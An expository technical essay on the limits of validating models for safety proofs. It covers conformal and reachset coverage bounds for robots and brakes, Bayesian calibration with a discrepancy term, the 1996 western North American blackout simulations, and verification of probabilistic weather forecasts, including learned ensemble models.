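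A coverage figure measured on random motions may not hold when a planning program chooses the motions, even if the surroundings stay the same. Suppose a model covers 99% of an arm's randomly chosen motions, and the planner compares 1,000 possible motions and picks the fastest one that is safe according to the model. About ten of the 1,000 will fall outside the model's coverage. If the arm overshoots at high speed in a way the model misses, those ten will be among the fastest, and the planner will tend to choose one of them. The model could then fail for most of the motions the robot performs, even though the 99% figure was correct. Someone who wanted to cause a collision could also search for these motions deliberately.

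Engineers can make the bound relevant again by repeating the tests with the planner they intend to use. But any later change to the planner changes the distribution of motions, so the old tests no longer support the bound. An adversary can also adapt to whatever the tests covered. Monitors that check the model's fit while the robot is running can catch some of these mismatches, though possibly too late to prevent harm.

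### Sets too large to use

If an engineer allows uncertainty in enough places, ConfID can find scaling factors for any data. In the pendulum model, noise enters every reading directly, so even a model in which gravity pointed upwards could be widened until it contained the measurements. The fit between a widened model and its data is therefore no evidence that the nominal equations are right. The size of the sets is more informative, because bad equations require wider sets to contain the data.

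Wide sets make proofs harder. Lindemann and colleagues give the example of a robot that must come within 0.6 units of two locations with a probability of at least 95%, but knows those locations only from noisy sensors. Split conformal prediction gives a bound, C, on the sensor error, and the robot must then come within 0.6 − C of the measured locations. If C is 0.1, the robot must come within 0.5 units, and a plan that does this may well exist. If C is greater than 0.6, the required distance is negative, so no plan can pass, including plans that would have worked in reality.

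ConfID had a related problem with the KUKA robot, where the friction in a joint changes abruptly as it passes through zero speed. The method's bound on the error of its linear approximation grew at each step, and for the models built for simulation conformance it grew without limit over several steps. The team could still report how often the linear approximation contained the data, but an engineer could not have used the resulting sets to prove that the arm would not hit anything. The team chose where to add uncertainty in the other robot models partly to avoid this problem.

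A model that predicts larger sets can still miss some measurements. Lützow and Althoff compared two ways of widening models of simulated systems. In one, uncertainty entered where it did in the true system. In the other, engineers could only add an error to the final measurement. The second way gave sets that were 88% larger on average by their measure, yet some of these models still failed to contain measurements from new runs. When a disturbance's effect depends on what the system is doing, an added error of fixed size is too large at some moments and too small at others. Knowing where the uncertainty enters helped keep the sets smaller and contain the new measurements.

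### Joining models of separate parts

Different suppliers often make the parts of a machine, and testing each part separately is easier than waiting for the finished product. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) proved that if the model of each part is reachset conformant, the combined model is too. This holds when one part feeds another, when parts work side by side, and when a part's earlier outputs return as its inputs. In the first case, the first model's reachable set contains every output the first part can produce. If the second model takes that whole set as its input, its own reachable set contains every output the second part can produce in response.

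For the statistical bound to carry over to the complete machine, each part's test runs must also be exchangeable with its runs inside that machine, meaning that shuffling the old and new runs would not change their joint probabilities. A brake pad tested on a bench at pressures an engineer chose meets this condition only if the finished car produces similar pressures in similar proportions. The bound also depends on the total number of scaling factors across all the parts.

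The team demonstrated the approach on a real car brake with eight braking runs from 100 km/h, at varied temperatures and with the brake dry, wet and after corrosion. No single-valued model fitted all the runs well. A model widened to contain six of them also contained the other two, but it had six scaling factors fitted to six runs, so its guaranteed average coverage is 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. All eight runs used the same disc, pad and sequence of commanded pressures, and the team acknowledge that useful guarantees would need considerably more runs, with more varied commands.

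They then doubled a setting in the software that controls the brake pressure, and in the next run the pressure briefly left the predicted set. They enlarged the set to contain that run, so testing the new model would require further runs.

Finally, the team joined a neural network that predicts the brake pressure to a separate model of the friction. The joined model contained all the measurements, but with 21 scaling factors across its two parts and only eight runs, the formula guarantees no coverage. The joined model also gave a wider range of possible braking force than a model of the whole brake based on physical knowledge.

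## The 1996 blackout and the grid model that predicted stability

Widening a model allows for its errors but doesn't correct them. Engineers who need a single prediction usually calibrate the model's parameters instead, adjusting them until its output fits data. More data bring the parameters closer to their true values if the equations have the right form, but can make engineers more confident in wrong values if they don't. In August 1996, the standard model of the western North American power grid lacked several controls that acted on the real grid. When engineers later simulated the faults that had cut off power to 7.49 million customers that month, the model predicted that the grid would remain stable.

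### A straight line fitted to a machine with friction

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied wrongly formed models with an imaginary machine, for which they could choose the truth themselves. The machine turns effort, x, into work, y. The model is a straight line, y = βx, where β is the efficiency, the rate at which the machine would convert effort into work if it lost nothing. The true efficiency is 0.65. The machine also has friction, which takes a larger share of the work as effort rises, so the work it really does is

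0.65x / (1 + 0.05x).

Friction takes about 5% of the work at an effort of 1 and about 17% at an effort of 4. An engineer who fits the straight line by least squares will, with enough data, arrive at an average of the ratio of work to effort, in which high efforts count most. That ratio is below 0.65 at every effort above zero, so the fitted efficiency comes out too low. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, gives the estimates for three ranges of effort, with the uncertainty of each estimate, as a standard deviation, in brackets:

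| Observations | Efforts from 0.1 to 2 | Efforts from 0.1 to 4 | Efforts from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

With efforts from 2 to 6, the estimate barely moves as observations accumulate, but the engineer becomes more certain of it. The true value lies 5 standard deviations above the estimate after 11 observations and 17 above it after 91. At low efforts, friction matters less and noise matters more, and one set of 31 observations happened to give 0.656, close to the true value. More data would have moved the estimate away from the true value, towards 0.605.

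The wrong efficiency can still predict better than the true one. At an effort of 6, the machine does 3.0 units of work. A line with the fitted efficiency of 0.565 predicts 3.4, while a line with the true efficiency predicts 3.9, because the fitted value partly accounts for friction. An engineer who measured the true efficiency in a separate experiment and put it into the model would make the predictions worse. But the fitted value's allowance for friction is only right on average over the efforts in the data. At an effort of 20, the fitted line predicts 11.3 units, and the machine does 6.5.

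In O'Hagan's second example, someone puts an object into a hot medium that is itself cooling, so the object warms up and then cools. The model's curve also rises and falls, but it uses the wrong formula for the cooling. When O'Hagan fitted the model to 91 readings taken before time 1, it predicted a peak temperature of 19.4 (with a standard deviation of about 1.6) at time 5.0. The real peak was 12.2, at time 2.2. When the readings extended to time 4, past the peak, the model put the peak at 11.9 and time 2.5. But its estimate of the initial heating rate, which is really 10, went from 10.6 to 12.8. The model could not match the whole curve, so fitting the peak more closely made its estimate of the initial rate worse.

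### A term for what the model leaves out

Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), objected to the usual practice of fitting a model and then making predictions as if the fitted numbers were correct. They proposed to include the model's structural discrepancy in the calculation:

observation = model(x, parameter) + discrepancy(x) + noise.

In the simple machine, the model is the straight line, the parameter is the efficiency, and the discrepancy is the work lost to friction. *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models* (2015) shows that the original version also multiplies the model's output by an unknown coefficient. O'Hagan omits this coefficient in his later talks. Kennedy and O'Hagan tried the method on measurements from a radioactive release at Tomsk, in Russia, and on a simulated nuclear accident.

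An engineer rarely knows the shape of the discrepancy, so Kennedy and O'Hagan describe it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves whose values at neighbouring points tend to be similar. In the simplest version, the engineer assumes before seeing any data that the discrepancy is as likely to be positive as negative at every point. The engineer then uses the data to infer which curves are plausible.

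With this term in the model, the estimate of the machine's efficiency still misses the true value, but it is much less certain, and more data no longer make it confidently wrong. Predictions within the range of the data are accurate and improve as data accumulate. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, also found by mathematical analysis that the method can give unreasonable parameter values but that its predictions of the physical response are more robust.

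The parameter stays uncertain because the data show only the sum of the model's output and the discrepancy. At an effort of 4, the machine does 2.17 units of work. An efficiency of 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.43 gives this total, and so does an efficiency of 0.55 with a discrepancy of −0.03. The same is true at every other effort, so each possible efficiency has a discrepancy curve that makes it fit the data perfectly. Statisticians call such a parameter not identifiable. More observations measure the total more precisely but do not help divide it between the model and the discrepancy. According to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026), the engineer's initial assumptions about the discrepancy can therefore keep influencing the estimate however much data is collected.

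Outside knowledge can settle the division. Someone who understands friction knows that the machine loses nothing at zero effort, and that losses are negligible just above zero and then grow. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan built this knowledge into the Gaussian process by requiring the discrepancy to start at zero with no slope and to fall as effort rises. The method recovered the true efficiency only with realistic assumptions of this kind. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) concludes more generally that an accurate estimate always requires some assumption about the form of the discrepancy. This requirement is awkward in practice, because engineers who know exactly what their model leaves out can often add it to the model.

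Some statisticians avoid the problem by defining the "true" parameter as the value that brings the model closest to reality, as *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) describes. That value is unique, but it depends on the range over which the engineer measures closeness. For the simple machine it would be 0.605 for efforts up to 2 and 0.565 for efforts up to 4, so it is no longer a property of the machine. More varied data are a better remedy where engineers can get them. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) recommends fitting several outputs, or several operating conditions, at once. For example, an engineer who also measured the heat from friction could tell a low efficiency from a high loss.

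Outside the range of the data, there are no observations from which to estimate the discrepancy. The Gaussian process returns towards its average of zero, leaving only the fitted line to make the prediction. With observations at efforts up to 4, O'Hagan's prediction at 6 is still acceptable, but predictions get worse at higher efforts. The method reports more uncertainty there, but O'Hagan warns that its stated range may still be too narrow to contain the truth. Extrapolating safely would require knowing how friction behaves at untested efforts.

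### Seventy-five seconds on 10 August 1996

In the western North American grid, hydroelectric plants in British Columbia and the Pacific Northwest send power south to California. Some travels on alternating-current lines across the Oregon border, and some on a 1,361-kilometre direct-current line that ends near Los Angeles. Generators at the two ends of a route this long can swing against each other, making the power on the lines rise and fall about once every four seconds. The swings normally die away, and engineers use a damping ratio to measure how fast. At 8% damping, each swing is about 60% as large as the one before. At 0% the swings continue unchanged, and at negative damping they grow.

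The 10th of August was a very hot Saturday, and the lines south were heavily loaded. According to *Model Validation for the August 10,1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999), programmes to protect migrating fish had reduced generation at the lower Columbia River power plants, which normally help hold up the voltage along the route. Two major lines were already out of service. At 15:42, a third sagged close to a tree and disconnected, and its 1,300 megawatts moved to other lines.

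About five minutes later, a faulty relay disconnected another line, and an overloaded line sagged into a tree. At 15:47:37, malfunctioning protection equipment began to disconnect thirteen generators at the McNary power plant, one by one. Power and voltage started to oscillate across the grid. For up to 40 seconds the swings neither grew nor died away. Then automatic generation control, which adjusts power plants to restore the scheduled flows, replaced much of the lost power with power from plants further upriver. This strained the lines more and lowered the voltage further. The equipment at the northern end of the direct-current line reached its limits whenever the voltage dipped, so that line's power began to oscillate too, and the swings grew faster.

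At 15:48:52, 75 seconds after the first McNary generator tripped, the lines between Oregon and California disconnected. The grid broke into four islands, and customers lost 30,390 megawatts of supply.

### Replaying the event in the standard model

Kosterev and colleagues at the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs transmission lines in the Northwest, replayed the event in a simulation. They started from the flows recorded just before the last lines failed. They modelled the behaviour of generators, controls and customers' equipment using the region's standard database, which contained data from the individual utilities. Planners used the same models to decide how much power the lines could safely carry.

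In the simulation, the grid stabilised after losing the McNary generators. Voltages did not decay, and the direct-current line delivered constant power. The grid's frequency dipped by only 60% of the recorded amount. In a discussion printed with the paper, engineers at Powertech Labs, a Canadian company that had analysed the event separately, put the standard model's damping at 8.1%. The real grid's damping fell to −7.62%, which makes each swing 1.6 times as large as the one before. A proof that the model remained stable after these faults could have been correct even though the real grid became unstable.

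The real grid had also been well damped that morning. Hauer and Dagle (1999), in *Review of Recent Reliability Issues and System Events*, list the values that engineers later calculated from recordings of the day:

| Time | Event | Damping |
|---|---|---|
| 10:52 | Routine test | 8.4% |
| 14:52 | A major line trips | 3.7% |
| 15:42 | Another major line trips | 3.5% |
| 15:47:40 | Oscillation starts | −3.1% |
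| 15:48:50 | Just before the breakup | −6.3% |

Engineers in that region regarded damping below 4% as dangerous. The figures for the final oscillation differ slightly from those of Kosterev and colleagues because the two analyses covered different parts of the recordings. A model with about 8% damping would have looked realistic to anyone who compared it only with the morning's test.

Kosterev and colleagues made five changes before the simulation reproduced the blackout:

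| Part of the grid | Standard model | Revised model | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-current line | Two terminals with simplified controls | Four terminals with detailed controls | Missing structure |
| Automatic generation control | Absent | Present at three power plants | Missing structure |
| Large steam turbines | Produce more power as soon as the frequency falls | Do not respond during the event | Wrong response, which an engineer could treat as a parameter |
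| Voltage control on the lower Columbia | Several controls and limits absent | Controls and limits that act within minutes | Missing structure |
| Customers' equipment in the Northwest and Canada | Draws a constant current | A mixture of electric motors and other equipment | Wrong form, with new parameters for the mixture |

Most of the errors were structural. Engineers usually left automatic generation control out of such simulations, which cover only a minute or two. Without it, no adjustment to the rest of the model would have made three power plants raise their output at the right moment. The model of the direct-current line could not represent how the older and newer sets of equipment at the line's northern end behaved differently as the voltage fell.

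The steam turbines are harder to classify. In the standard model, they respond at once to a fall in frequency. In many real plants, depending on how the operators run them, the boiler takes minutes to supply more steam. Kosterev and colleagues switched off the modelled response for all the large units, which amounts to setting a parameter to zero. This is cruder than modelling each boiler, but it brought the simulated dip in frequency very close to the recorded one.

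With all five changes, the simulation followed the recordings through each stage:

| Stage | Recorded | Revised simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillation begins | 0.266 swings a second, damping 0% | 0.247 swings a second, damping 0% |
| After automatic generation control acts | 0.242, damping −2.66% | 0.237, damping −2.62% |
| Just before the breakup | 0.217, damping −7.62% | 0.208, damping −6.35% |

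The simulated voltages, power flows and frequency also agreed well with the recordings, and so did the timing of the swings in different parts of the grid.

### Two models that match the same blackout

The close match in damping is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because Kosterev and colleagues chose the share of demand that came from motors partly to fit the recording. After the first four changes, the simulated grid was still more stable than the real one, so they tried several versions of the model of customers' equipment to improve the comparison. They had a good physical reason to include motors, because people were running air conditioners and irrigation pumps on a hot Saturday in August. But nobody had measured how much of the whole region's demand came from motors that afternoon.

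The frequency dip is better evidence, because the simulation matched it as soon as the modeled steam turbines stopped responding, and engineers had independent reasons to expect that the real turbines hadn't responded. The recordings also covered many quantities in different places, which would be harder to match by accident than a single oscillation.

Powertech's engineers nevertheless matched the growing oscillation with a different model. They left out motors and made part of the demand in the Northwest and British Columbia draw constant power regardless of voltage. This alone moved their simulation most of the way from well damped to unstable, and after they added automatic generation control the damping was −3.2%. They also used a simpler model of the direct-current line and raised a limit in its controls from 5 to 9 degrees to make it behave roughly like the real one. The new limit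 made up for something the model did not contain, as the low efficiency did in the simple machine. Kosterev and colleagues replied that the change had no physical basis.

The two groups also explained the blackout differently. Powertech's engineers thought that the grid had become unstable as soon as the last lines and generators were lost, and that the direct-current line and automatic generation control had only modified the result. In their model, retuning the stabilising controls at three power plants in southern California removed the growing oscillation. They argued that the grid would have become unstable even with much healthier voltages, and adding a bank of capacitors to support the voltage at one site improved the damping only from −3.2% to −2.7%. Kosterev and colleagues found that capacitors at three sites would have prevented the outage. These results do not directly conflict,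 because the groups did not test the same equipment, but a utility that read only one analysis would probably have spent its money differently depending on which one it read.

The recordings could not settle the dispute. Part of the case for blaming the direct-current line rested on small timing differences between swings in different places. Hauer and Dagle pointed out that the recording system could delay one channel by as much as half a second relative to another. Each swing took a little over four seconds, so a half-second delay was more than a tenth of a cycle and could have produced differences close to those in the analysis. Records of how controls in the Southwest behaved were fragmentary, and three months after the blackout the list of generators that had disconnected was still incomplete. Hauer and Dagle considered the role of the direct-current line an open question.

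Western engineers had met this problem before. In 1977 they tested the grid by briefly switching on a very large resistor at the Chief Joseph dam, then adjusted their generator model until it matched the response. The match was good, but the parameters were physically impossible. They then found realistic parameters that matched equally well. Hauer and Dagle report that many hundreds of later calibration studies also lacked a unique answer, and that engineers used physical realism to reduce the number of candidates. At Chief Joseph, realism could rule out only the impossible set. In 1996 realism could not decide the matter by itself, because motors and constant-power equipment both exist.

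### Whether the repaired model fits other events

Kosterev and colleagues made nearly the same argument against Powertech's model, writing that a good fit for one condition might not be a good fit for others. The argument applies equally to their own model, because they had fitted it to the same 90 seconds. A model with enough adjustable parameters can reproduce the peculiarities of a single event as well as its causes, which statisticians call overfitting. The usual test is to keep the parameters fixed and predict an event that wasn't used to choose them.

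John Hauer, who had worked on the region's oscillation problems for years, suggested such a test in the printed discussion, asking whether the improved model also reproduced recordings of earlier generator trips at the Palo Verde power plant in Arizona. He received no comparison in reply, but was promised further results with the new model of the direct-current line. Utilities had meanwhile begun using the revised models, on an interim basis, to set limits on how much power the lines could carry. Errors in these models could be expensive even without a blackout. Because the standard software represented the direct-current line poorly, operators had to lower one set of limits by 150 megawatts for the summer of 1997.

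Hauer and Dagle thought that a model calibrated against one disturbance would very probably fail to match others. They recommended calibrating against many disturbances, using recordings from key places across the grid. Large disturbances are rare and not always informative, so they also recommended running staged tests and recording the small fluctuations that are always present. Later tests supported at least one of the five changes. When western utilities deliberately disconnected large generators in 2001, the remaining plants again supplied much less extra power than the older models predicted.

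Evidence against the standard model predated the blackout. From 1988, a group of engineers compared the region's models with tests and disturbances. They found that the models exaggerated the danger of a faster oscillation, at about 0.7 swings a second, and understated the danger of the slow one between Canada and California. The models also made power plants look too responsive. Hauer and Dagle write that the group had already reported all the technical problems that the utilities identified after the blackout. Hauer had belonged to the group and was partly defending its work, and in the printed discussion he made a possible exception for the direct-current line. But the group had presented its findings in writing before August 1996, and the planners' models had hardly changed. Utilities were cutting engineering staff as they prepared for deregulation, and the people who understood the warnings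 were leaving.

### Rules for checking grid models

North American planners now have to make such comparisons regularly under reliability standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which utilities in the United States and much of Canada must follow. One standard, MOD-033, took effect in 2017 and required planners to compare their models with the real grid at least once every 24 months. One comparison covers steady flows. For the other, planners replay a recorded disturbance, as Kosterev and colleagues did, or wait for the next one if none has occurred. Separate standards require the owners of large generators to check the models of their voltage and turbine controls against measured responses, typically every ten years.

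These rules would probably have exposed the problem with the steam turbines before 1996, since any large loss of generation shows how far the frequency falls. They would have been less likely to expose the problem with the direct-current line, which appeared only when voltages were unusually low. A planner can comply by replaying one local disturbance every two years, far fewer than Hauer and Dagle recommended. Planners also write their own guidelines under MOD-033 for how large a difference is unacceptable, so one planner could have to investigate a mismatch that another could ignore.

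Solar plants have since introduced a new kind of error. They connect to the grid through inverters, which convert direct current to alternating current and have controls that determine within a fraction of a second whether to stay connected. On 16 August 2016, a wildfire in southern California caused faults on nearby transmission lines, and solar plants stopped producing about 1,200 megawatts of power. Many of the inverters had misread the briefly distorted voltage as a collapse in the grid's frequency, which had barely changed. Others had stopped supplying current because the voltage was low, a response that many planning models did not include.

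An engineer can add the response to low voltage to an ordinary planning model. The misread frequency is harder to model because these models represent the voltage by its size and phase and leave out the detailed shape of its wave. A distortion in that shape caused the inverters to misread the frequency, so no choice of model parameters could have reproduced the error. Engineers can simulate the full wave, but the calculation is much slower and requires details of the inverters' software that manufacturers may not want to share. In October 2023, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write further standards for solar plants, wind farms and batteries, including rules on validating models of this equipment.

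## Weather forecasts and whether stated probabilities come true

Kosterev and colleagues had a single blackout to compare with their model, but weather forecasters can check their forecasts every day. Forecasters have developed much of the standard method for testing stochastic models. Safety proofs need such tests because a proved bound on a probability depends on the probabilities in the model. If a drone's model puts the chance of a dangerous gust at one in a thousand per flight, but such gusts actually occur once in fifty flights, a correct proof based on that model will greatly understate the danger.

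Forecasters get probabilities from an ensemble. They take their best estimate of the atmosphere's current state, perturb it slightly in many ways, and run each version forward. ENS, the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), has 50 perturbed members. If 15 of them produce rain in Paris on Thursday, the raw forecast is a 30% chance of rain.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

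One day's weather cannot show whether a 30% chance of rain was the right forecast. Forecasts have probability calibration if events given a probability of p happen with frequency p (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004, *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*). A reliability diagram shows this for yes-or-no events. The tester takes all the days with a forecast of about 30%, calculates how often it rained, and plots that frequency against the forecast, then does the same for 10%, 20% and so on. The points should lie near the diagonal. With 200 independent days in the 30% group, the frequency will usually vary by chance between 24% and 36% even if the forecasts are calibrated.

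A temperature forecast is a probability distribution, so testers check it with the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability the forecast gave to values at or below the one observed. If the forecast gave a 70% chance of 18 degrees or less, and the temperature was 18, the PIT value is 0.7. When the forecasts are right, the temperature falls below their 10% mark on 10% of days, below their 20% mark on 20% of days, and so on, so a histogram of PIT values is flat. For ensembles, testers make a rank histogram by sorting each day's members from coldest to warmest and counting how often the observation falls in each position among them. With 50 members there are 51 positions, and each should come up on about 2% of days.

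Suppose a forecaster always gets the centre of the distribution right but states a standard deviation of 1 degree, when the real one is 2 degrees. Both distributions are normal. The forecast's 10% mark lies 1.28 degrees below its centre. That is only 0.64 of a real standard deviation, and 26% of temperatures fall below it. The full histogram has the shape of a U:

| PIT value | Share of days if the forecast is right | Share of days with the narrow forecast |
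|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1, and 0.9 to 1 | 10% each | 26.1% each |
| 0.1 to 0.2, and 0.8 to 0.9 | 10% each | 7.6% each |
| 0.2 to 0.3, and 0.7 to 0.8 | 10% each | 6.0% each |
| 0.3 to 0.4, and 0.6 to 0.7 | 10% each | 5.3% each |
| 0.4 to 0.5, and 0.5 to 0.6 | 10% each | 5.0% each |

The forecaster's 90% intervals contain the temperature on 59% of days. The error is much worse for rare events. Cold with a stated chance of one in a hundred happens on 12% of days, and cold with a stated chance of one in a million happens about once in 115 days.

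Forecasts that are too wide produce a rank histogram with a hump in the middle, and a constant bias produces a slope, but these shapes are only hints. Hamill (2001) warned in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* that an unreliable ensemble can still produce a flat histogram. Errors in the observations also change the shape, so a noisy thermometer can make a good forecast look too narrow.

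### A bad forecaster with a flat histogram

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated an example of Hamill's. Each day, the state of the atmosphere determines the mean temperature, and the actual temperature varies around it with a standard deviation of 1. An ideal forecaster knows the mean and states exactly this distribution. Hamill's forecaster has one of three students, chosen at random, make each day's forecast. One student's forecasts are half a degree too warm, another's are half a degree too cold, and the third's have the right mean but a standard deviation of 1.3. A climatological forecaster ignores the day's weather and always states the long-run distribution of temperatures.

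| Over 10,000 simulated days | Ideal | Hamill's | Climatological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperatures inside the 90% intervals | 90.0% | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| Average width of those intervals | 3.29 | 3.62 | 4.65 |
| Average score (CRPS, lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

All three forecasters have almost perfectly flat PIT histograms, although every forecast from Hamill's forecaster is wrong. The two biased students together produce too many values at both ends of the histogram, and the third produces too many in the middle. These errors nearly cancel, so the long-run probabilities are almost right. When Hamill's forecaster gives a 1% chance of heat above some level, it occurs on about 1.3% of days overall, but on 3.4% of the days when the student who forecasts too cold makes the forecast.

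Gneiting and colleagues concluded that forecasters should make their distributions as sharp as they can while keeping them calibrated. Sharpness is how narrow the distributions are. It depends only on the forecasts, whereas probability calibration also depends on what happens. Calibration alone can be easy to achieve. Gneiting and colleagues tested a naive method at a wind farm in the Pacific Northwest. The method used the current wind speed as the forecast for two hours later and based the spread on its 19 latest errors. Its 90% intervals contained 89.2% of 5,136 observations.

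Forecast errors that cancel out over a year are dangerous for a safety proof if they are correlated with particular conditions. A forecast that exaggerates gusts in calm weather and understates them in storms is useless to a drone's operators. Gneiting and colleagues define a stricter property that requires probability calibration in every subsequence of the forecasts. Testers can't check every subsequence with finite data, but they can check the ones that matter to the proof, such as forecasts for storms, winter nights or a particular valley.

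### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. The rule is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating the probabilities they believe. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected penalty is

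q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is smallest when p = q. Scoring by the absolute difference would be a bad rule, because a forecaster who believed in a 30% chance of rain would do best to state 0%.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to whole distributions. It applies the Brier score to the event "the temperature is at most y" for every threshold y and integrates the results. For an ensemble, the CRPS equals the average distance between the members and the observation, minus half the average distance between pairs of members. The score is in degrees, and for a single-value forecast it equals the absolute error.

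The CRPS is proper, but it responds weakly to errors in the tails of a distribution. In the example of the narrow forecast, one-in-a-million events happen once in 115 days, yet the average CRPS is only 8% worse than that of a forecast with the right spread (1.22 degrees compared with 1.13). The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density at the observed value, penalises unexpected values in the tails much more. It is also less robust, since a few outliers can dominate the average.

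### Checking a fitted model and checking its arithmetic

Engineers often fit stochastic models by Bayesian methods, which produce a distribution over parameter values, called the posterior, instead of one best value. A posterior predictive check tests whether the fitted model can generate data like the real data. The engineer draws parameters from the posterior, simulates a data set as large as the real one, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The engineer then compares the real value of some important feature with its simulated values. For the brake model that treats weak stops as independent, the feature might be the largest number of weak stops in any week. If the real figure is ten, and only two of the thousand simulations reach it, the independence assumption is probably wrong, even if the model gets the overall rate of weak stops exactly right. The check is lenient because it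 uses the same data that shaped the posterior, so comparing the simulations with data kept out of the fit is a stricter test.

Simulation-based calibration has a similar name but a different purpose. Its steps are:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior, the distribution that the engineer assumed before seeing data.
2. Simulate data from the model with that value.
3. Run the fitting software on the simulated data to get draws from the posterior.
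4. Record the rank of the original value among those draws.

Over many repetitions, the ranks should form a flat histogram. If they don't, the software is computing the posterior wrongly. Fitting the model again for every simulated data set takes a lot of computation, though running many fits in parallel helps, according to *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), a guide to building and checking such models.

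These four steps use no real-world observations. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) presents the procedure as a test of algorithms within a given Bayesian model. The straight-line model of O'Hagan's machine would pass, because every simulated data set would come from a machine without friction. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version that draws the parameters from the posterior for the real data, so it checks the software on parameter values that are plausible given those data. The model still generates the simulated data, so this version cannot reveal a missing variable either.

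### How many forecasts a small probability needs

Suppose a model gives an event a probability of p = 1%, and the true probability is q = 2%. In n independent forecasts, the stated probability implies an average of np events, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). A tester who accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a correct model will reject it when the count exceeds the average by 1.645 standard deviations. To catch the error 80% of the time, this threshold must lie 0.842 standard deviations below the average count that the true probability produces:

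np + 1.645√(np(1 − p)) = nq − 0.842√(nq(1 − q)).

Solving for n gives

n = [(1.645√(p(1 − p)) + 0.842√(q(1 − q))) / (q − p)]² ≈ 793.

Over 800 forecasts, the event happens 8 times on average if the model is correct, and 16 times if the true probability is double what the model states. The tester rejects the model if the event happens 13 or more times. The normal approximation is slightly off here, so the test rejects a correct model about 6% of the time instead of 5%. At one forecast a day, collecting the data would take a little over two years.

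If the stated probability is one in a million and the true probability is two in a million, the same formula gives about 8 million forecasts to detect the error, or 22,000 years at one a day. Small probabilities that are wrong by a large factor are much easier to catch. The forecaster with the narrow distribution would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one "one-in-a-million" cold day within a year, and a single such day would cast serious doubt on the forecasts. Daily weather data can therefore expose a badly wrong claim about rare events without being enough to confirm a correct one to within a factor of two.

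These figures assume independent forecasts. If forecasts come in groups of m, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the count grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and so does the number of forecasts needed. For daily forecasts of damaging wind in 50 towns in one region, with a correlation of 0.3 between towns, the factor is 15.7. The tester then needs about 12,600 forecasts, which take 251 days to collect, compared with 16 days if the towns were independent. Correlation in time has the same effect, so the days of a week-long heatwave don't count as seven separate tests. Hamill therefore advises that the cases in a significance test be far enough apart in time and space to count as independent.

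Large data sets can hide this problem. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone. However, they defined records separately for each grid cell and calendar month, and they acknowledge that one event can count many times in neighbouring cells.

### How learned ensembles score

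Since about 2022, neural networks trained on decades of past weather have competed with models based on physical equations. Several newer networks produce ensembles, and their developers train them to minimise the CRPS. ECMWF put such a system, AIFS-ENS, into operation in 2025. It creates different ensemble members by adding random noise inside the network, as *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) explains.

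Learned ensembles now lead on average scores. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google DeepMind model. Its design was fixed on data from 2022, and its weather forecasts were then tested on 2023. It had a significantly better CRPS than ENS on 99.2% of the combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, up to 15 days ahead. Its five-day forecasts were about as good as ENS forecasts made 27 hours later. For cyclones in 2023 and 2024, its average position error at five days was 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for ENS. A smaller model, *Sonny-ENS* (2026), beat ENS on 96% of 570 combinations for 2022, and its CRPS was 8.3% better on the main targets. Halving the spread in the temperature example changed the CRPS by about the same amount, so a lead of this size does not show that a model's small probabilities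 are right.

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found this kind of gap when they independently tested two Google DeepMind ensembles, GenCast and FGN, on tropical cyclones from 2025. FGN gave a higher probability density to the storm's observed position than ENS did for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score. But the rank histograms for the strongest winds at each place were U-shaped for both learned models, with the larger excess at the top, which means the wind too often exceeded every member's forecast. The histogram for ENS had a hump, which indicates too much spread. That is usually the safer error for someone who needs an upper bound on the chance of destructive wind.

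The average score can favour the model that predicts peak winds less accurately. In an earlier set of storms, Chalumeau and colleagues found that GenCast had a better CRPS around cyclones than FourCastNet 3, a learned ensemble from Nvidia, but underestimated peak winds more at short and intermediate lead times. The reference data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. ERA5 itself underestimates the strongest cyclone winds, which complicates the comparison.

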